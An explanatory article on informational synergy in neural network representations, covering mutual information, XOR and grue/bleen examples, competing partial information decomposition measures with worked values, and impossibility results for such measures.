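# Informational synergy in learned representations: how it is measured and what it says about single neurons

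## What it means for a neuron to carry no meaning on its own

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers. Each position in that list is a neuron (or "unit"), and the number that a given input produces there is the neuron's activation. Engineers do not decide in advance what any one neuron should respond to. That is determined during training, which adjusts the strengths of the network's connections until the outputs are good. Researchers therefore have to examine the network to find out what it has learned. The obvious first step is to run thousands of inputs through it, pick out the ones that activate a single neuron most, and see what they share.

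The inputs that activate a neuron sometimes share something obvious, but often they don't. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have repeatedly found neurons that activate for several unrelated concepts, and these "polysemantic" neurons are widespread. *Disentangled Representations via Synergy Minimization* (Ver Steeg, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2017) proposes informational synergy as a reason why single neurons can make so little sense. A group of neurons has synergy with respect to some quantity when the neurons together give information about it that none of them gives alone. If a network stores much of what it has learned this way, a researcher who studies its neurons one at a time will not find it.

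### Neurons as random variables

A trained network normally gives the same activations every time it receives the same input, so the randomness in its activations comes from the inputs. When images are drawn at random from some collection, a neuron's activation varies from draw to draw, and so does the joint pattern of activations across a group of neurons. That joint pattern, treated as one random variable, is the group's representation of the input. The probabilities of these activations and patterns depend on the collection of images.

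The state of a layer with *d* neurons is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) and much other work call activation space. The neuron basis is the set of axes with one axis per neuron. The computer stores the numbers in this basis, but rotated axes would describe the same points without losing information. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) separates two lines of research on this basis. One looks for specialised single units, while the other studies the whole state and looks for meaningful directions, which need not line up with any neuron. Questions about synergy fall between the two because they concern how information about something is divided among the axes.

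That "something" is the target, the variable the researcher wants to read from the neurons. It can be the label of an image, the brightness of one input pixel, whether a text is in French, or the network's own state a moment later. Saying that a neuron carries no information on its own always means that it carries none about a particular target.

### Entropy and mutual information

Claude Shannon's information theory measures uncertainty with a quantity called entropy. For a variable *X* whose outcomes *x* have probabilities *p(x)*, the entropy is

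H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x))

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has two outcomes of probability ½, so its entropy is ½·1 + ½·1 = 1 bit, which matches the single yes-or-no question it takes to find out how the coin landed. A coin that comes up heads three times in four is easier to guess and has an entropy of about 0.81 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

Mutual information is the average amount by which one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

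I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains in *Y*, on average, once *X* is known. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, illustrate this with two linked coins. Each looks fair by itself, but the second lands the same way up as the first 80% of the time. Before seeing the first coin, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the second. Afterwards the observer faces an 80/20 gamble, which has an entropy of about 0.72 bits. The coins therefore share about 0.28 bits.

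Mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, so it picks up any statistical relationship, including curved ones that an ordinary correlation coefficient misses. But it measures only the amount of information. Timme and Lapish point out that if two neurons share 0.05 bits, that number doesn't even show whether one excites or inhibits the other. Similarly, a neuron could hold a great deal of information about an image's label in a scrambled order that no person could put into words. Having information about a target is a necessary but fairly weak condition for a neuron to be meaningful.

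### Two neurons that are useless apart

The standard example of synergy uses two neurons, each either off (0) or on (1). Across the inputs, each neuron is on half the time, independently of the other. The target is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two neurons, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Target | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ¼ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ¼ |
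| 1 | 0 | 1 | ¼ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ¼ |

The target is 1 in half of the cases, so its entropy is 1 bit. An observer who sees only neuron 1 is left with the first two rows if it is off and the last two if it is on. In both cases, the target is 0 in one remaining row and 1 in the other, so the observer still has 1 bit of uncertainty. Neuron 1 therefore gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits about the target, and neuron 2 gives 0 bits for the same reason. An observer who sees both neurons is left with a single row and no uncertainty, so the pair gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit, all of it synergistic.

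Ver Steeg and colleagues use this example to distinguish statistical independence from a lack of synergy, two things people easily confuse. A common way to make a representation understandable is to make its units independent of one another. The two neurons here are already independent, yet their synergy is as high as it can be.

The synergy in this example also depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are, up to a constant factor, the sum and difference of the two activations. Either coordinate alone determines the target, because the sum is 1 exactly when the neurons differ and the difference is 0 exactly when they match. The rotation doesn't change the layer's total information about the target, even though neither original neuron carried any of that information alone.

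Synergy about one target also doesn't make a neuron meaningless in general. Suppose neuron 1 is on for French text and neuron 2 is on for text that contains a question. Both are easy to label, but they are perfectly synergistic about the property "French or a question, and not both", which few people would ask about.

### Grue, bleen and the jellyfish

Ver Steeg and colleagues illustrate their idea with an imaginary language that replaces "green" and "blue" with "grue", for whatever is green by day and blue at night, and "bleen", for whatever is blue by day and green at night. Blue eyes are bleen at noon and grue at midnight. Someone told that an object is grue must also know whether it is day or night to know its present colour. If the two words are equally likely, and so are day and night, the word and the time each give 0 bits about the present colour on their own, but together they give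 the full bit. The rule that combines them is again exclusive-or.

Then the authors add some jellyfish. The speakers of this language know two species, a poisonous one that is grue and a harmless one that is bleen. For them the safety advice is one word long. An English speaker has to warn people off jellyfish that are green in the daytime or blue at night, and it is now the English word that is useless without a clock. If the two species are equally common, the bits come out like this:

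| What the observer learns | Bits about how the jellyfish looks now | Bits about whether it is poisonous |
|---|---|---|
| "green" or "blue" | 1 | 0 |
| "grue" or "bleen" | 0 | 1 |
| day or night | 0 | 0 |
| "green" or "blue", and the time | 1 | 1 |
| "grue" or "bleen", and the time | 1 | 1 |

Both vocabularies are synergistic, English about poison and the other language about looks, and they are equally expressive once the time is added. A network trained to sort jellyfish by danger would benefit from a grue neuron, but a researcher who tested that neuron against ordinary colours alone would find no relationship.

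Synergy depends on how often each input occurs as well as on the target. If the observer meets jellyfish by day nine times out of ten, then "grue" nearly always means "looks green", and the word alone gives about 0.53 bits about the present look. This removes about half of the synergy, although the meaning of the word is the same.

Nelson Goodman, the philosopher who invented grue and bleen, used them to pose a different puzzle. In his version the switch happens once, at a fixed future date, and the question is why the green emeralds seen so far support the claim that all emeralds are green any better than the claim that all emeralds are grue. Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial because its definition includes a date, since a native speaker of the other language would have to define "green" using grue, bleen and the same date. Ver Steeg and colleagues accept this symmetry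 between the two languages, but distinguish them by specifying what is to be predicted and counting how many words each language needs to predict it.

They argue that when a model has to combine many factors to describe a simple observation, no single factor seems meaningful to people, and they call this "a common dysfunction in machine learning". Lowering the synergy, they suggest, should make individual units easier to interpret. The reasoning about single units is sound as far as it goes, because a unit with no information about a target cannot, on its own, help anyone predict it. They give much less support for calling the problem common. Their experiment compared an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it), constrained to keep one kind of synergy low, with other methods on images of three-letter words. They scored the quality of the reconstructions and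 how neatly each unit keeps to one letter, but they give no synergy values for ordinary trained networks, so the paper does not show how much synergy such networks have. They also allow that some synergy may be desirable, or even necessary.

### Where the idea came from

Neuroscientists asked this question about living cells well before anyone asked it about artificial ones. Once laboratories could record several nerve cells at once, they could check whether a group of cells gave more information about a stimulus than its members did separately. Gawne and Richmond, among others, had begun to measure this by 1993. In *Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Population Codes*, Schneidman, Bialek and Berry (2003) brought the various measures into one framework and worked through small examples, one of which shows especially clearly what single-cell recordings miss.

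An animal sees one of two equally likely stimuli. Each of two cells fires half of the time in response to the first stimulus and never in response to the second. Alone, either cell gives about 0.31 bits about which stimulus appeared. If exactly one of the cells fires each time the first stimulus appears, a spike from either cell means the first stimulus and silence from both means the second. The pair then gives a full bit, more than the 0.62 bits from adding the cells' separate contributions. If instead the cells always fire together or stay silent together, the second cell adds nothing, and the pair gives the same 0.31 bits as either cell. An experimenter who records one cell at a time cannot tell the two cases apart.

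Real nerve cells do not usually behave like the first pair. In *Synergy from Silence in a Combinatorial Neural Code*, Schneidman, Puchalla and colleagues (2011) summarise earlier estimates that small groups of cells in many neural systems carry mildly redundant information, meaning that the cells partly repeat one another. Those estimates average over all of a group's activity patterns, so redundancy in some patterns can mask synergy in others. Still, they are a reason not to assume that synergy is normal in neural codes, biological or artificial.

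Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, supplied most of the vocabulary that researchers now use. The older measures gave one number for a whole group, and that number could be negative, which made it hard to interpret as an amount of information. Williams and Beer attributed this to combining synergy and redundancy in a single figure. They proposed splitting the information that several sources give about a target into nonnegative parts that are unique to one source, redundant between sources, or synergistic.

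They also showed that synergy depends on which variable is the target. In one of their examples, two sources have a third of a bit of synergy about a three-valued target. If the target and one source are instead used to predict the other source, the synergy drops to zero, because the old target determines that source by itself. Mutual information between two variables, by contrast, is the same in both directions.

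### What remains in dispute

Researchers agree about exclusive-or but disagree about how to measure synergy when neurons provide some of the same information, as neurons in real networks nearly always do. Ver Steeg and colleagues conceded in 2017 that decades of work had produced no consensus, and that has not changed much. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that some of the requirements behind the competing measures contradict one another, so no measure can satisfy them all. They advise choosing a measure to suit the data and the problem. They also complain that AI researchers use "synergy" loosely, for anything from interactions inside a network to the gains from a team of AI agents. Researchers are still proposing new measures. For example, *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) lists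 four existing approaches and adds another.

The evidence so far on whether most learned representations are synergistic is patchy. In *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Ehrlich (2022) studied small image classifiers and found that the number of neurons an observer must see together to get the label information falls from layer to layer and over the course of training. If training reliably produced synergy, one would expect that number to rise. In large language models, Riedl and Rosas report synergy in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. Their units are attention heads, larger components that each contain many neurons, and their target is the units' own later activity, so the result does not settle anything about how single neurons relate to human concepts.

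It is also unclear how much of the difficulty of interpreting single neurons is due to synergy. Researchers disagree about how hard neurons are to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control how a language model handled subject-verb agreement, and they dispute the assumption that neurons are generally uninterpretable. When a neuron does respond to many unrelated things, there are explanations other than synergy. The network may be representing more features than it has neurons. Or, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, it may have enough neurons for every feature but represent the features along directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

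## How synergy between two neurons and a target is defined

Williams and Beer's partial information decomposition (PID) splits the information two neurons provide about a target into four parts, or atoms: the redundancy that both neurons provide, the unique information of each, and the synergy. Researchers disagree about how to measure synergy because mutual information doesn't determine all four atoms, so one must be defined separately.

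### Three equations for four unknowns

Call the neurons Z₁ and Z₂ and the target T. Let I₁ and I₂ be the information that each neuron gives about T alone, and I₁₂ the information that they give together. If R is the redundancy, U₁ and U₂ the unique information and S the synergy, then

I₁ = R + U₁

I₂ = R + U₂

I₁₂ = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Anyone who knows how often each combination of activations and target occurs can calculate the three numbers on the left, but there are four unknowns on the right.

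In an AND gate, the target is on only when both neurons are on. If each neuron is on for half of the inputs, independently of the other, the target is on for a quarter of them and has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The two neurons together determine the target, so they give all 0.811 bits. When neuron 1 is off, the target must be off, and when neuron 1 is on, the target is equally likely to be on or off. Knowing only neuron 1 therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, so neuron 1 gives 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, and so does neuron 2.

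The three mutual informations do not determine the atoms. Each neuron's unique information must be 0.311 − R, and the synergy must be 0.189 + R, but any R between 0 and 0.311 satisfies all three equations without making an atom negative. If R is 0, the two neurons give entirely separate information and the synergy is 0.189 bits. If R is 0.311, they give the same information and the synergy is 0.5 bits.

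What the equations do settle is the difference between synergy and redundancy:

S − R = I₁₂ − I₁ − I₂

Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, represent the possible nonnegative decompositions as points on a line segment. Moving along it in one direction lowers both unique atoms and raises redundancy and synergy, all by the same amount. Choosing a point requires one more number, which most researchers supply by defining redundancy. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 proposals since 2010. Five measures are enough for most of the rest of the subject. Two of them, whole-minus-sum synergy and correlational importance, are not part of a PID.

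### Whole-minus-sum synergy

The simplest approach is to subtract what the neurons give separately from what they give together:

whole-minus-sum synergy = I₁₂ − I₁ − I₂

For the AND gate this is 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits. The formula uses only mutual information, and Griffith (2014), in *Quantifying Synergistic Information*, traces a measure that is identical to it for two neurons back to 1954.

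As the equations show, this quantity is synergy minus redundancy, so the two can cancel. Griffith constructs an example. Both neurons carry the same random letter, and each also carries its own random binary digit. The target consists of the letter and the exclusive-or of the two digits, 1 bit each. The letter is available from either neuron and the exclusive-or only from both, so there is 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. But each neuron alone gives 1 bit about the target, so the quantity is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, and a researcher who relied on it would wrongly conclude that there is neither redundancy nor synergy.

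A positive value of the measure means there must be some synergy, as long as redundancy can't be negative. A value of zero or below can occur with a lot of synergy or with none.

### Union synergy

Griffith and Christof Koch wanted to subtract the information that the neurons give separately without counting any of it twice. Their idea was to keep each neuron's relationship with the target exactly as it is, and then to rearrange everything else so that the pair gives as little information as possible. That minimum is the union information, and synergy is whatever the real pair gives beyond it:

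union synergy = I₁₂ − min I_q(Z₁,Z₂;T)

The minimum is taken over all joint distributions *q* in which each neuron has the same joint distribution with the target as in the real data: q(z₁,t) = p(z₁,t) and q(z₂,t) = p(z₂,t).

In the AND gate, when the target is off, each neuron is off two times in three. The neurons' activations are independent overall in the real data, but the constraint doesn't require this. We can therefore build a substitute in which, whenever the target is off, both neurons are off together with probability 2/3 and on together with probability 1/3. Each neuron keeps the same relationship with the target, but neuron 2 is now an exact duplicate of neuron 1, so the pair gives only 0.311 bits. This is the minimum, because a pair can't give less information than one of its members. The union synergy is therefore 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits.

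There is a principled reason for ignoring the correlation between the neurons. For two neurons, union synergy is the synergy atom of a PID known as BROJA, after the initials of Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay. Van Santen and colleagues explain that in this PID a neuron has no unique information exactly when someone could imitate it by adding noise to the other neuron's activation, and so could do without it. They also repeat an argument by Bertschinger and colleagues that no definition of redundancy can give less synergy than union synergy does, provided that it depends only on how each neuron relates to the target and never produces a negative atom. Such a definition must give the real pair and every substitute the same redundancy, and that redundancy has to be large in the most redundant substitute.

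A drawback is that union synergy can be positive where few people would expect it. Suppose two neurons each copy a binary target with a 10% error rate, and their errors are independent. Each gives 0.531 bits about the target, and together they give 0.742 bits because an observer can trust them more when they agree. In the substitute, the neurons err together, so the union information is 0.531 bits and the union synergy is 0.211 bits. Union synergy thus includes the benefit of a second noisy reading, even though both neurons copy the same target and each is useful alone.

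Van Santen and colleagues' comparison also includes a case in which exactly one of the two neurons is active on each input, and its level of activity matches the target. Each neuron is silent half the time and so gives half a bit. Together they give the full bit, which is the sum of their separate contributions. In the substitute, however, the neurons are active together or silent together, so the pair gives only half a bit and the union synergy is the remaining half bit.

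Ver Steeg and colleagues liked the measure's properties but point out that the minimisation has no known formula in general, so they trained their networks with a different measure.

### Correlational importance

The measure they used comes from neuroscience. It concerns an observer who knows how each neuron responds to the target but treats the neurons' responses as independent of each other once the target is given. Such an observer would assign the target the probabilities

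p_ind(t|z₁,z₂) = p(t)·p(z₁|t)·p(z₂|t) / Σ p(t′)·p(z₁|t′)·p(z₂|t′)

where the sum runs over all target values t′. Correlational importance is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities p(t|z₁,z₂) and these simplified ones. The divergence is the cost, in bits, of using one set of probabilities when another is correct.

In the AND gate, the simplified observer makes an error only when both neurons are on. The target is then certainly on, but the observer gives this a probability of only 75%. Each neuron is on in a third of the cases where the target is off, and the observer, treating the neurons as independent in those cases, concludes that both are on in a ninth of them. The error amounts to log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits, and since it occurs on a quarter of inputs, the correlational importance is 0.104 bits.

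Correlational importance is useful because it bounds the information that a simple decoder loses. Ver Steeg and colleagues could also guarantee that it was zero by building the decoder out of single-neuron statistics. However, it isn't synergy in the PID sense. Its value for the AND gate is 0.104, and setting S to that value would require R = −0.085, which is impossible in a decomposition with nonnegative atoms. Griffith cites a case in which the correlational importance is 0.0145 bits, more than the 0.0140 bits that the neurons together give about the target, and concludes that it measures something fundamentally different from synergy.

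### Minimum mutual information

Another option is to assume that the neurons overlap as much as they possibly can. The redundancy is then whatever the weaker neuron gives, and the equations supply the rest:

R = min(I₁, I₂)

S = I₁₂ − max(I₁, I₂)

The synergy is the information about the target that two neurons carry together, minus the information carried by the more informative neuron alone. Computing it requires no optimisation, and Van Santen and colleagues report that it is popular in neuroscience and physiology. For the AND gate, both it and union synergy are 0.5 bits.

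The problem appears when the neurons are two independent fair bits and the target is the pair itself. Each neuron gives a different bit of the target, so it seems obvious that they neither overlap nor cooperate. Whole-minus-sum synergy is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Union synergy is also 0, because the joint distribution of each neuron with the target already determines the full distribution of both neurons and the target. But minimum mutual information gives one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, because it compares only how much information each neuron carries about the target, not whether they carry the same information.

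Williams and Beer's original measure has the same defect. It takes the minimum separately for each value of the target, but in this example both neurons give one bit about every value, so the minimum is still one bit. Harder and colleagues raised this objection soon afterwards. They proposed that when the target is the pair of sources itself, the redundancy should equal the mutual information between the two sources. This is called the identity property, and much of the later work on PID is a dispute about whether to accept it.

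### Shared exclusions

One response was to define redundancy through the possibilities that both neurons rule out. This is the approach of *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information* (2020), whose measure goes by the name of shared exclusions. Suppose neuron 1 has activation z₁ and neuron 2 has z₂. Someone who sees either neuron can be sure of the statement "Z₁ = z₁ or Z₂ = z₂", and that statement is the knowledge they share. For each outcome, the redundancy is the amount by which the shared statement raises the probability of the true target value:

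r(t; z₁, z₂) = log₂ [ p(t | Z₁ = z₁ or Z₂ = z₂) / p(t) ]

R is the average of this over all outcomes, and S again follows from the equations.

For the pair of independent bits, the target has four equally likely values, labelled here A, B, C and D. If the true value is A, neuron 1 rules out C and D, and neuron 2 rules out B and D. Both rule out D, which leaves three values, so the shared information is log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. The other outcomes work the same way, so this measure gives a redundancy of 0.415 bits and a synergy of 0.415 bits.

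Whether that is a mistake depends on how one thinks of the target, and Liardi and colleagues describe two views. If the target is a pair with two components, the neurons have nothing in common. If it is a single variable with four states, both neurons rule out the same state, which looks like real overlap. Most researchers accept that renaming outcomes shouldn't change any information, so both descriptions should give the same answer, but it is unclear which intuition to give up.

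The redundancy can also be negative. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, explain this with exclusive-or, in which neither neuron gives any information alone. When both neurons are 0, the target is 0. The shared statement is that at least one neuron is 0, which leaves three equally likely patterns, only one of which has a target of 0. This shared knowledge is misleading because it lowers the probability of the true value from 1/2 to 1/3, so the redundancy is log₂(2/3) = −0.585 bits. The equations then give each neuron +0.585 bits of unique information. Matthias and colleagues defend this reading, but they accept that anyone who proposes negative atoms has to show what those atoms mean.

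### The measures side by side

The table lists values for the examples in bits, with synergy under each definition from the fourth column onwards. Griffith and Van Santen and colleagues calculated many of the entries, and the others follow from the formulas above.

| Example | Both neurons | Each alone | Whole-minus-sum | Union synergy | Correlational importance | Minimum mutual information | Shared exclusions |
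|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.415 |
| AND gate | 0.811 | 0.311, 0.311 | 0.189 | 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.5 | 0.311 |
| Target is the pair itself | 2 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.415 |
| Shared letter plus exclusive-or | 2 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.415 |
| Neurons take turns | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two noisy copies | 0.742 | 0.531, 0.531 | −0.320 | 0.211 | 0 | 0.211 | 0.269 |
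| Gaussian, neurons correlated −0.10 | 1.64 | 0.21, 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 1.04 | – |
| Gaussian, neurons correlated 3/8 | 0.69 | 0.21, 0.60 | −0.11 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | – |
| Gaussian, neurons correlated 2/3 | 0.60 | 0.21, 0.60 | −0.21 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | – |

Shared exclusions gives the same synergy to exclusive-or as to a pair of neurons that report separate bits. The two cases differ only in their other atoms, so the synergy from this measure should be reported together with the redundancy. The last three rows have no entry because the formula conditions on exact activation values, which have probability zero when activations are continuous.

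### Two neurons with continuous activations

Activations in real networks are usually continuous, so an example with smooth distributions is useful. Ver Steeg and colleagues use two neurons and a target that jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, the multivariate version of the bell curve. All three variables have mean 0 and variance 1. This does not limit the example, because shifting or rescaling a variable does not change mutual information. Neuron 1 has a correlation of r₁ = 1/2 with the target, and neuron 2 has a correlation of r₂ = 3/4. The correlation *c* between the two neurons can vary.

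For Gaussian variables, the information about the target is ½·log₂(1/v), where *v* is the variance of the target that remains after the observation. A single neuron leaves 1 − r², so neuron 1 gives ½·log₂(1/0.75) = 0.21 bits and neuron 2 gives ½·log₂(1/0.4375) = 0.60 bits. Both neurons together leave

v = (1 + 2·r₁·r₂·c − r₁² − r₂² − c²) / (1 − c²)

When c = −0.10, the numerator is 1 − 0.075 − 0.25 − 0.5625 − 0.01 = 0.1025 and the denominator is 0.99. The remaining variance is about 0.104, so the pair gives 1.64 bits about the target, roughly twice the sum of what the two neurons give separately. Whole-minus-sum synergy is 1.64 − 0.21 − 0.60 = 0.83 bits.

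To compute union synergy, we need the value of *c* at which the pair carries the least information about the target. The pair always carries at least the 0.60 bits that neuron 2 carries alone, and it carries exactly that much when c = r₁/r₂ = 2/3. The numerator is then 0.2431 and the denominator 0.5556, so v = 0.4375, the same variance that neuron 2 leaves by itself. At this correlation, neuron 1 is a degraded version of neuron 2 and adds no information. The union information is therefore 0.60 bits, whatever the real correlation is. At c = −0.10 the union synergy is 1.64 − 0.60 = 1.04 bits, and at c = 2/3 it is 0. Whole-minus-sum synergy at c = 2/3 is −0.21 bits, because it subtracts neuron 1's information even though neuron 2 already supplies it.

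A purely linear system can be this synergistic because combining the neurons can cancel interference. Both neurons rise with the target, which by itself would make them positively correlated. If they are slightly anticorrelated instead, whatever else drives them must push them in opposite directions, and a weighted sum cancels much of it out. Synergy also returns when the neurons are very strongly positively correlated. At c = 0.9 the pair gives 0.93 bits, 0.33 more than neuron 2 alone, because subtracting some of neuron 1 from neuron 2 removes the interference they share.

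Ver Steeg and colleagues plot union synergy and correlational importance over the whole range of *c* and find that they are high and low in similar places. They are zero at different values of *c*, though. Correlational importance is zero at c = r₁·r₂ = 3/8, where the neurons are independent once the target is known, but union synergy is 0.10 bits. At c = 2/3, where union synergy is zero, correlational importance is 0.09 bits, because an observer who assumes independence counts the same evidence twice. Training a network to minimise one measure won't in general minimise the other.

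Minimum mutual information agrees with union synergy throughout this example, and Van Santen and colleagues note that this holds for all Gaussian variables with a one-dimensional target. So researchers who model activations as Gaussian can use the simpler formula, but the choice between the two measures matters when they use other models.

### Properties that cannot hold together

One might hope that a cleverer definition would fix all of these flaws at once. Several proofs rule that out, and the most basic, by Matthias and colleagues, already applies to two neurons. It involves three properties that mutual information has:

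- **Nonnegativity.** No atom is less than zero.
- **Invariance under re-encoding.** Relabelling the values of a neuron or of the target changes nothing. (This covers changes to one neuron at a time, so it doesn't conflict with the fact that rotating the axes, which mixes neurons, can change synergy.)
- **The target chain rule.** If the target has two components, the redundancy about the whole equals the redundancy about the first component plus the redundancy about the second once the first is known.

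The proof takes two independent fair bits as the neurons. The target has two components, neuron 1's value and the exclusive-or of both neurons. The proof applies the chain rule, starting with neuron 1's value. Neuron 2 gives no information about that value, so this term has no redundancy. Once neuron 1's value is known, neuron 1 gives no further information about the exclusive-or, so the second term has no redundancy either. The total redundancy is 0.

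If we start with the exclusive-or, the redundancy is again 0, because neither neuron alone gives any information about it. But once the exclusive-or is known, either neuron determines neuron 1's value, so both supply the whole bit and the redundancy is 1. The total is therefore 1, although the target is the same and only the order of its components has changed.

A measure must give up at least one of these properties. Union synergy and minimum mutual information give up the chain rule, and shared exclusions gives up nonnegativity. Matthias and colleagues think re-encoding invariance is the hardest to abandon, since a person's uncertainty about tomorrow's weather shouldn't depend on whether the forecast is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. They also show that allowing negative atoms isn't enough to keep the chain rule. A measure with both the chain rule and invariance must still violate one of two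 much weaker demands. The first is that a neuron with no information about the target shares no information about it. The second is that two neurons which each determine the target share all the information about it. Shared exclusions violates the first, since it assigns −0.585 bits of shared information to the two neurons in exclusive-or.

Their counterexamples use discrete variables, and they leave open whether a measure restricted to continuous ones could escape.

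With three neurons, the identity property also conflicts with nonnegative atoms. In the key example, from Rauh and colleagues, the neurons are two independent bits and their exclusive-or, and the target consists of all three. Any two of the neurons are independent and determine the whole target, so the identity property requires that they share no information about it. But each neuron gives 1 bit about a target that has only 2 bits, so some of them must overlap if no atom is negative. Union synergy satisfies nonnegativity, invariance and the identity property for two neurons, and this example shows why it can't be extended to three while keeping all of these properties. Similarly, *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) proves that a chain rule for the neurons, rather than the target, is compatible with nonnegative atoms for two neurons but not for three or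 more.

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, go further with the same example. They compare it with a second system in which the target is three independent bits. In both systems, each target bit is available from one neuron alone and also from the other two neurons jointly. Under their axioms, which include the identity property for independent neurons, the two systems have identical atoms. But the neurons give 2 bits about the target in the first system and 3 in the second, so no formula can recover the total from the atoms. Lyu and colleagues suggest dropping the requirement that the atoms add up to the total. Matthias and colleagues object that quantities which don't add up to the mutual information don't decompose it, and that names like "redundant" and "unique" lose their meaning.

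Lyu and colleagues also offer an explicit formula for two neurons that satisfies every axiom on their list. They replace neuron 1 with a stand-in that has the same relationship with the target but is independent of neuron 2 once the target is known. The redundancy is the mutual information between the stand-in and neuron 2. Their axioms require redundancy to be nonnegative, but not synergy, and Van Santen and colleagues found a case where the synergy is negative. If neuron 2 duplicates neuron 1 and the target copies them with a 10% error rate, both neurons carry the same 0.531 bits about the target. The formula gives a redundancy of only 0.320 bits, so the synergy is −0.211 bits.

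### What holds whichever measure one prefers

Much of what a researcher wants to know about a pair of neurons doesn't depend on the choice. The balance S − R is the same under every PID, so two researchers with different measures will always agree on whether synergy or redundancy dominates. Van Santen and colleagues also give limits that hold for every PID with nonnegative atoms:

max(0, I₁₂ − I₁ − I₂) ≤ S ≤ I₁₂ − max(I₁, I₂)

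The lower limit on synergy is whole-minus-sum synergy, or zero if that is negative. The upper limit is the synergy under minimum mutual information. For the AND gate, every nonnegative measure must give between 0.189 and 0.5 bits. For exclusive-or, both limits are 1 bit. The limits are equal whenever one neuron gives no information about the target alone, or adds none to what the other gives.

This suggests that to argue synergy exists, one should show that the lower limit is above zero, and to argue there is little of it, that the upper limit is small. A positive synergy value under minimum mutual information is weak evidence for synergy, because no nonnegative measure gives a higher value. The limits do not apply to the shared-exclusions measure, which gives a synergy below the lower limit for exclusive-or and above the upper limit for two noisy copies.

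The gap between the limits can be wide. Van Santen and colleagues simulated pairs of binary variables that affect a binary target through a logistic model with no interaction term. Minimum mutual information gave appreciable synergy in 86% of cases, although 46% of cases had no net synergy. On average across the simulations, another nonnegative measure could have removed 68% of the synergy it gave. If a study finds synergy everywhere using this measure, most of that synergy may result from the choice of measure.

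They propose a further test that separates two sources of synergy. Among all distributions that match the real one on every pair of variables, including the pair of neurons, the test uses the one with the highest entropy, which is what one would expect from the pairwise relationships alone. The divergence between the real distribution and this one measures the structure that requires all three variables at once, and a standard likelihood-ratio test can show whether it is larger than expected by chance.

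Exclusive-or scores one bit on this test and the AND gate scores zero, although the AND gate has half a bit of union synergy. In a neural network, a single unit that adds two inputs and fires when the sum exceeds 1.5 computes AND, but no single unit that thresholds a weighted sum can compute exclusive-or. A target can therefore have PID synergy and still be easy to read from the neurons with a weighted sum. In Gaussian systems, where this three-way part is always zero, a weighted sum is always enough to read the target.

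What counts as an "interaction" depends on the scale of measurement. If the output of the AND gate is wrong one time in ten, the three-way part of the balance of synergy and redundancy rises from zero to 0.077 bits, although the underlying rule is the same. Van Santen and colleagues recommend reporting this balance, its pairwise and three-way parts, and the width of the range between the limits, and saying "net synergy" when only the balance has been established. Claiming that two neurons act jointly on a target also requires causal assumptions that no measure of synergy can supply, such as the absence of a hidden factor that drives both the neurons and the target.

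## How synergy is summarised for a whole layer

Most layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, which can carry information about a target in ways that two neurons can't. With three neurons, for example, neuron 3 might provide on its own the same information that neurons 1 and 2 provide only together. Williams and Beer's decomposition has a separate atom for each such arrangement. The number of atoms grows so fast that computing them all is impractical beyond about five neurons, so researchers use summary numbers instead.

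### How to read an atom, and how many there are

What distinguishes one atom from another is which groups of neurons give access to it. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon invariants*, set this out as a table of yes-or-no answers. For the arrangement just described, the answers are:

| Neurons observed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information available? | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

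The usual notation labels each atom of information with the smallest groups of neurons that provide it. Neurons inside one pair of braces must be observed together, and separate pairs of braces are alternatives. The atom {3}{12} is therefore the information available from neuron 3 alone or from neurons 1 and 2 together. It arises when neurons 1 and 2 are independent random bits, and neuron 3 and the target both equal their exclusive-or. The atom {2} is the unique information of neuron 2, {1}{2}{3} is information that every neuron provides, and {123} is information that requires all three. The atom {12}{13}{23} is available from any two neurons but from no single one.

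The answers must satisfy two rules. The whole layer gives access to everything, and adding a neuron to a group never removes access. The number of atoms is the number of tables that satisfy both.

| Neurons | Groups with a mutual information | Atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
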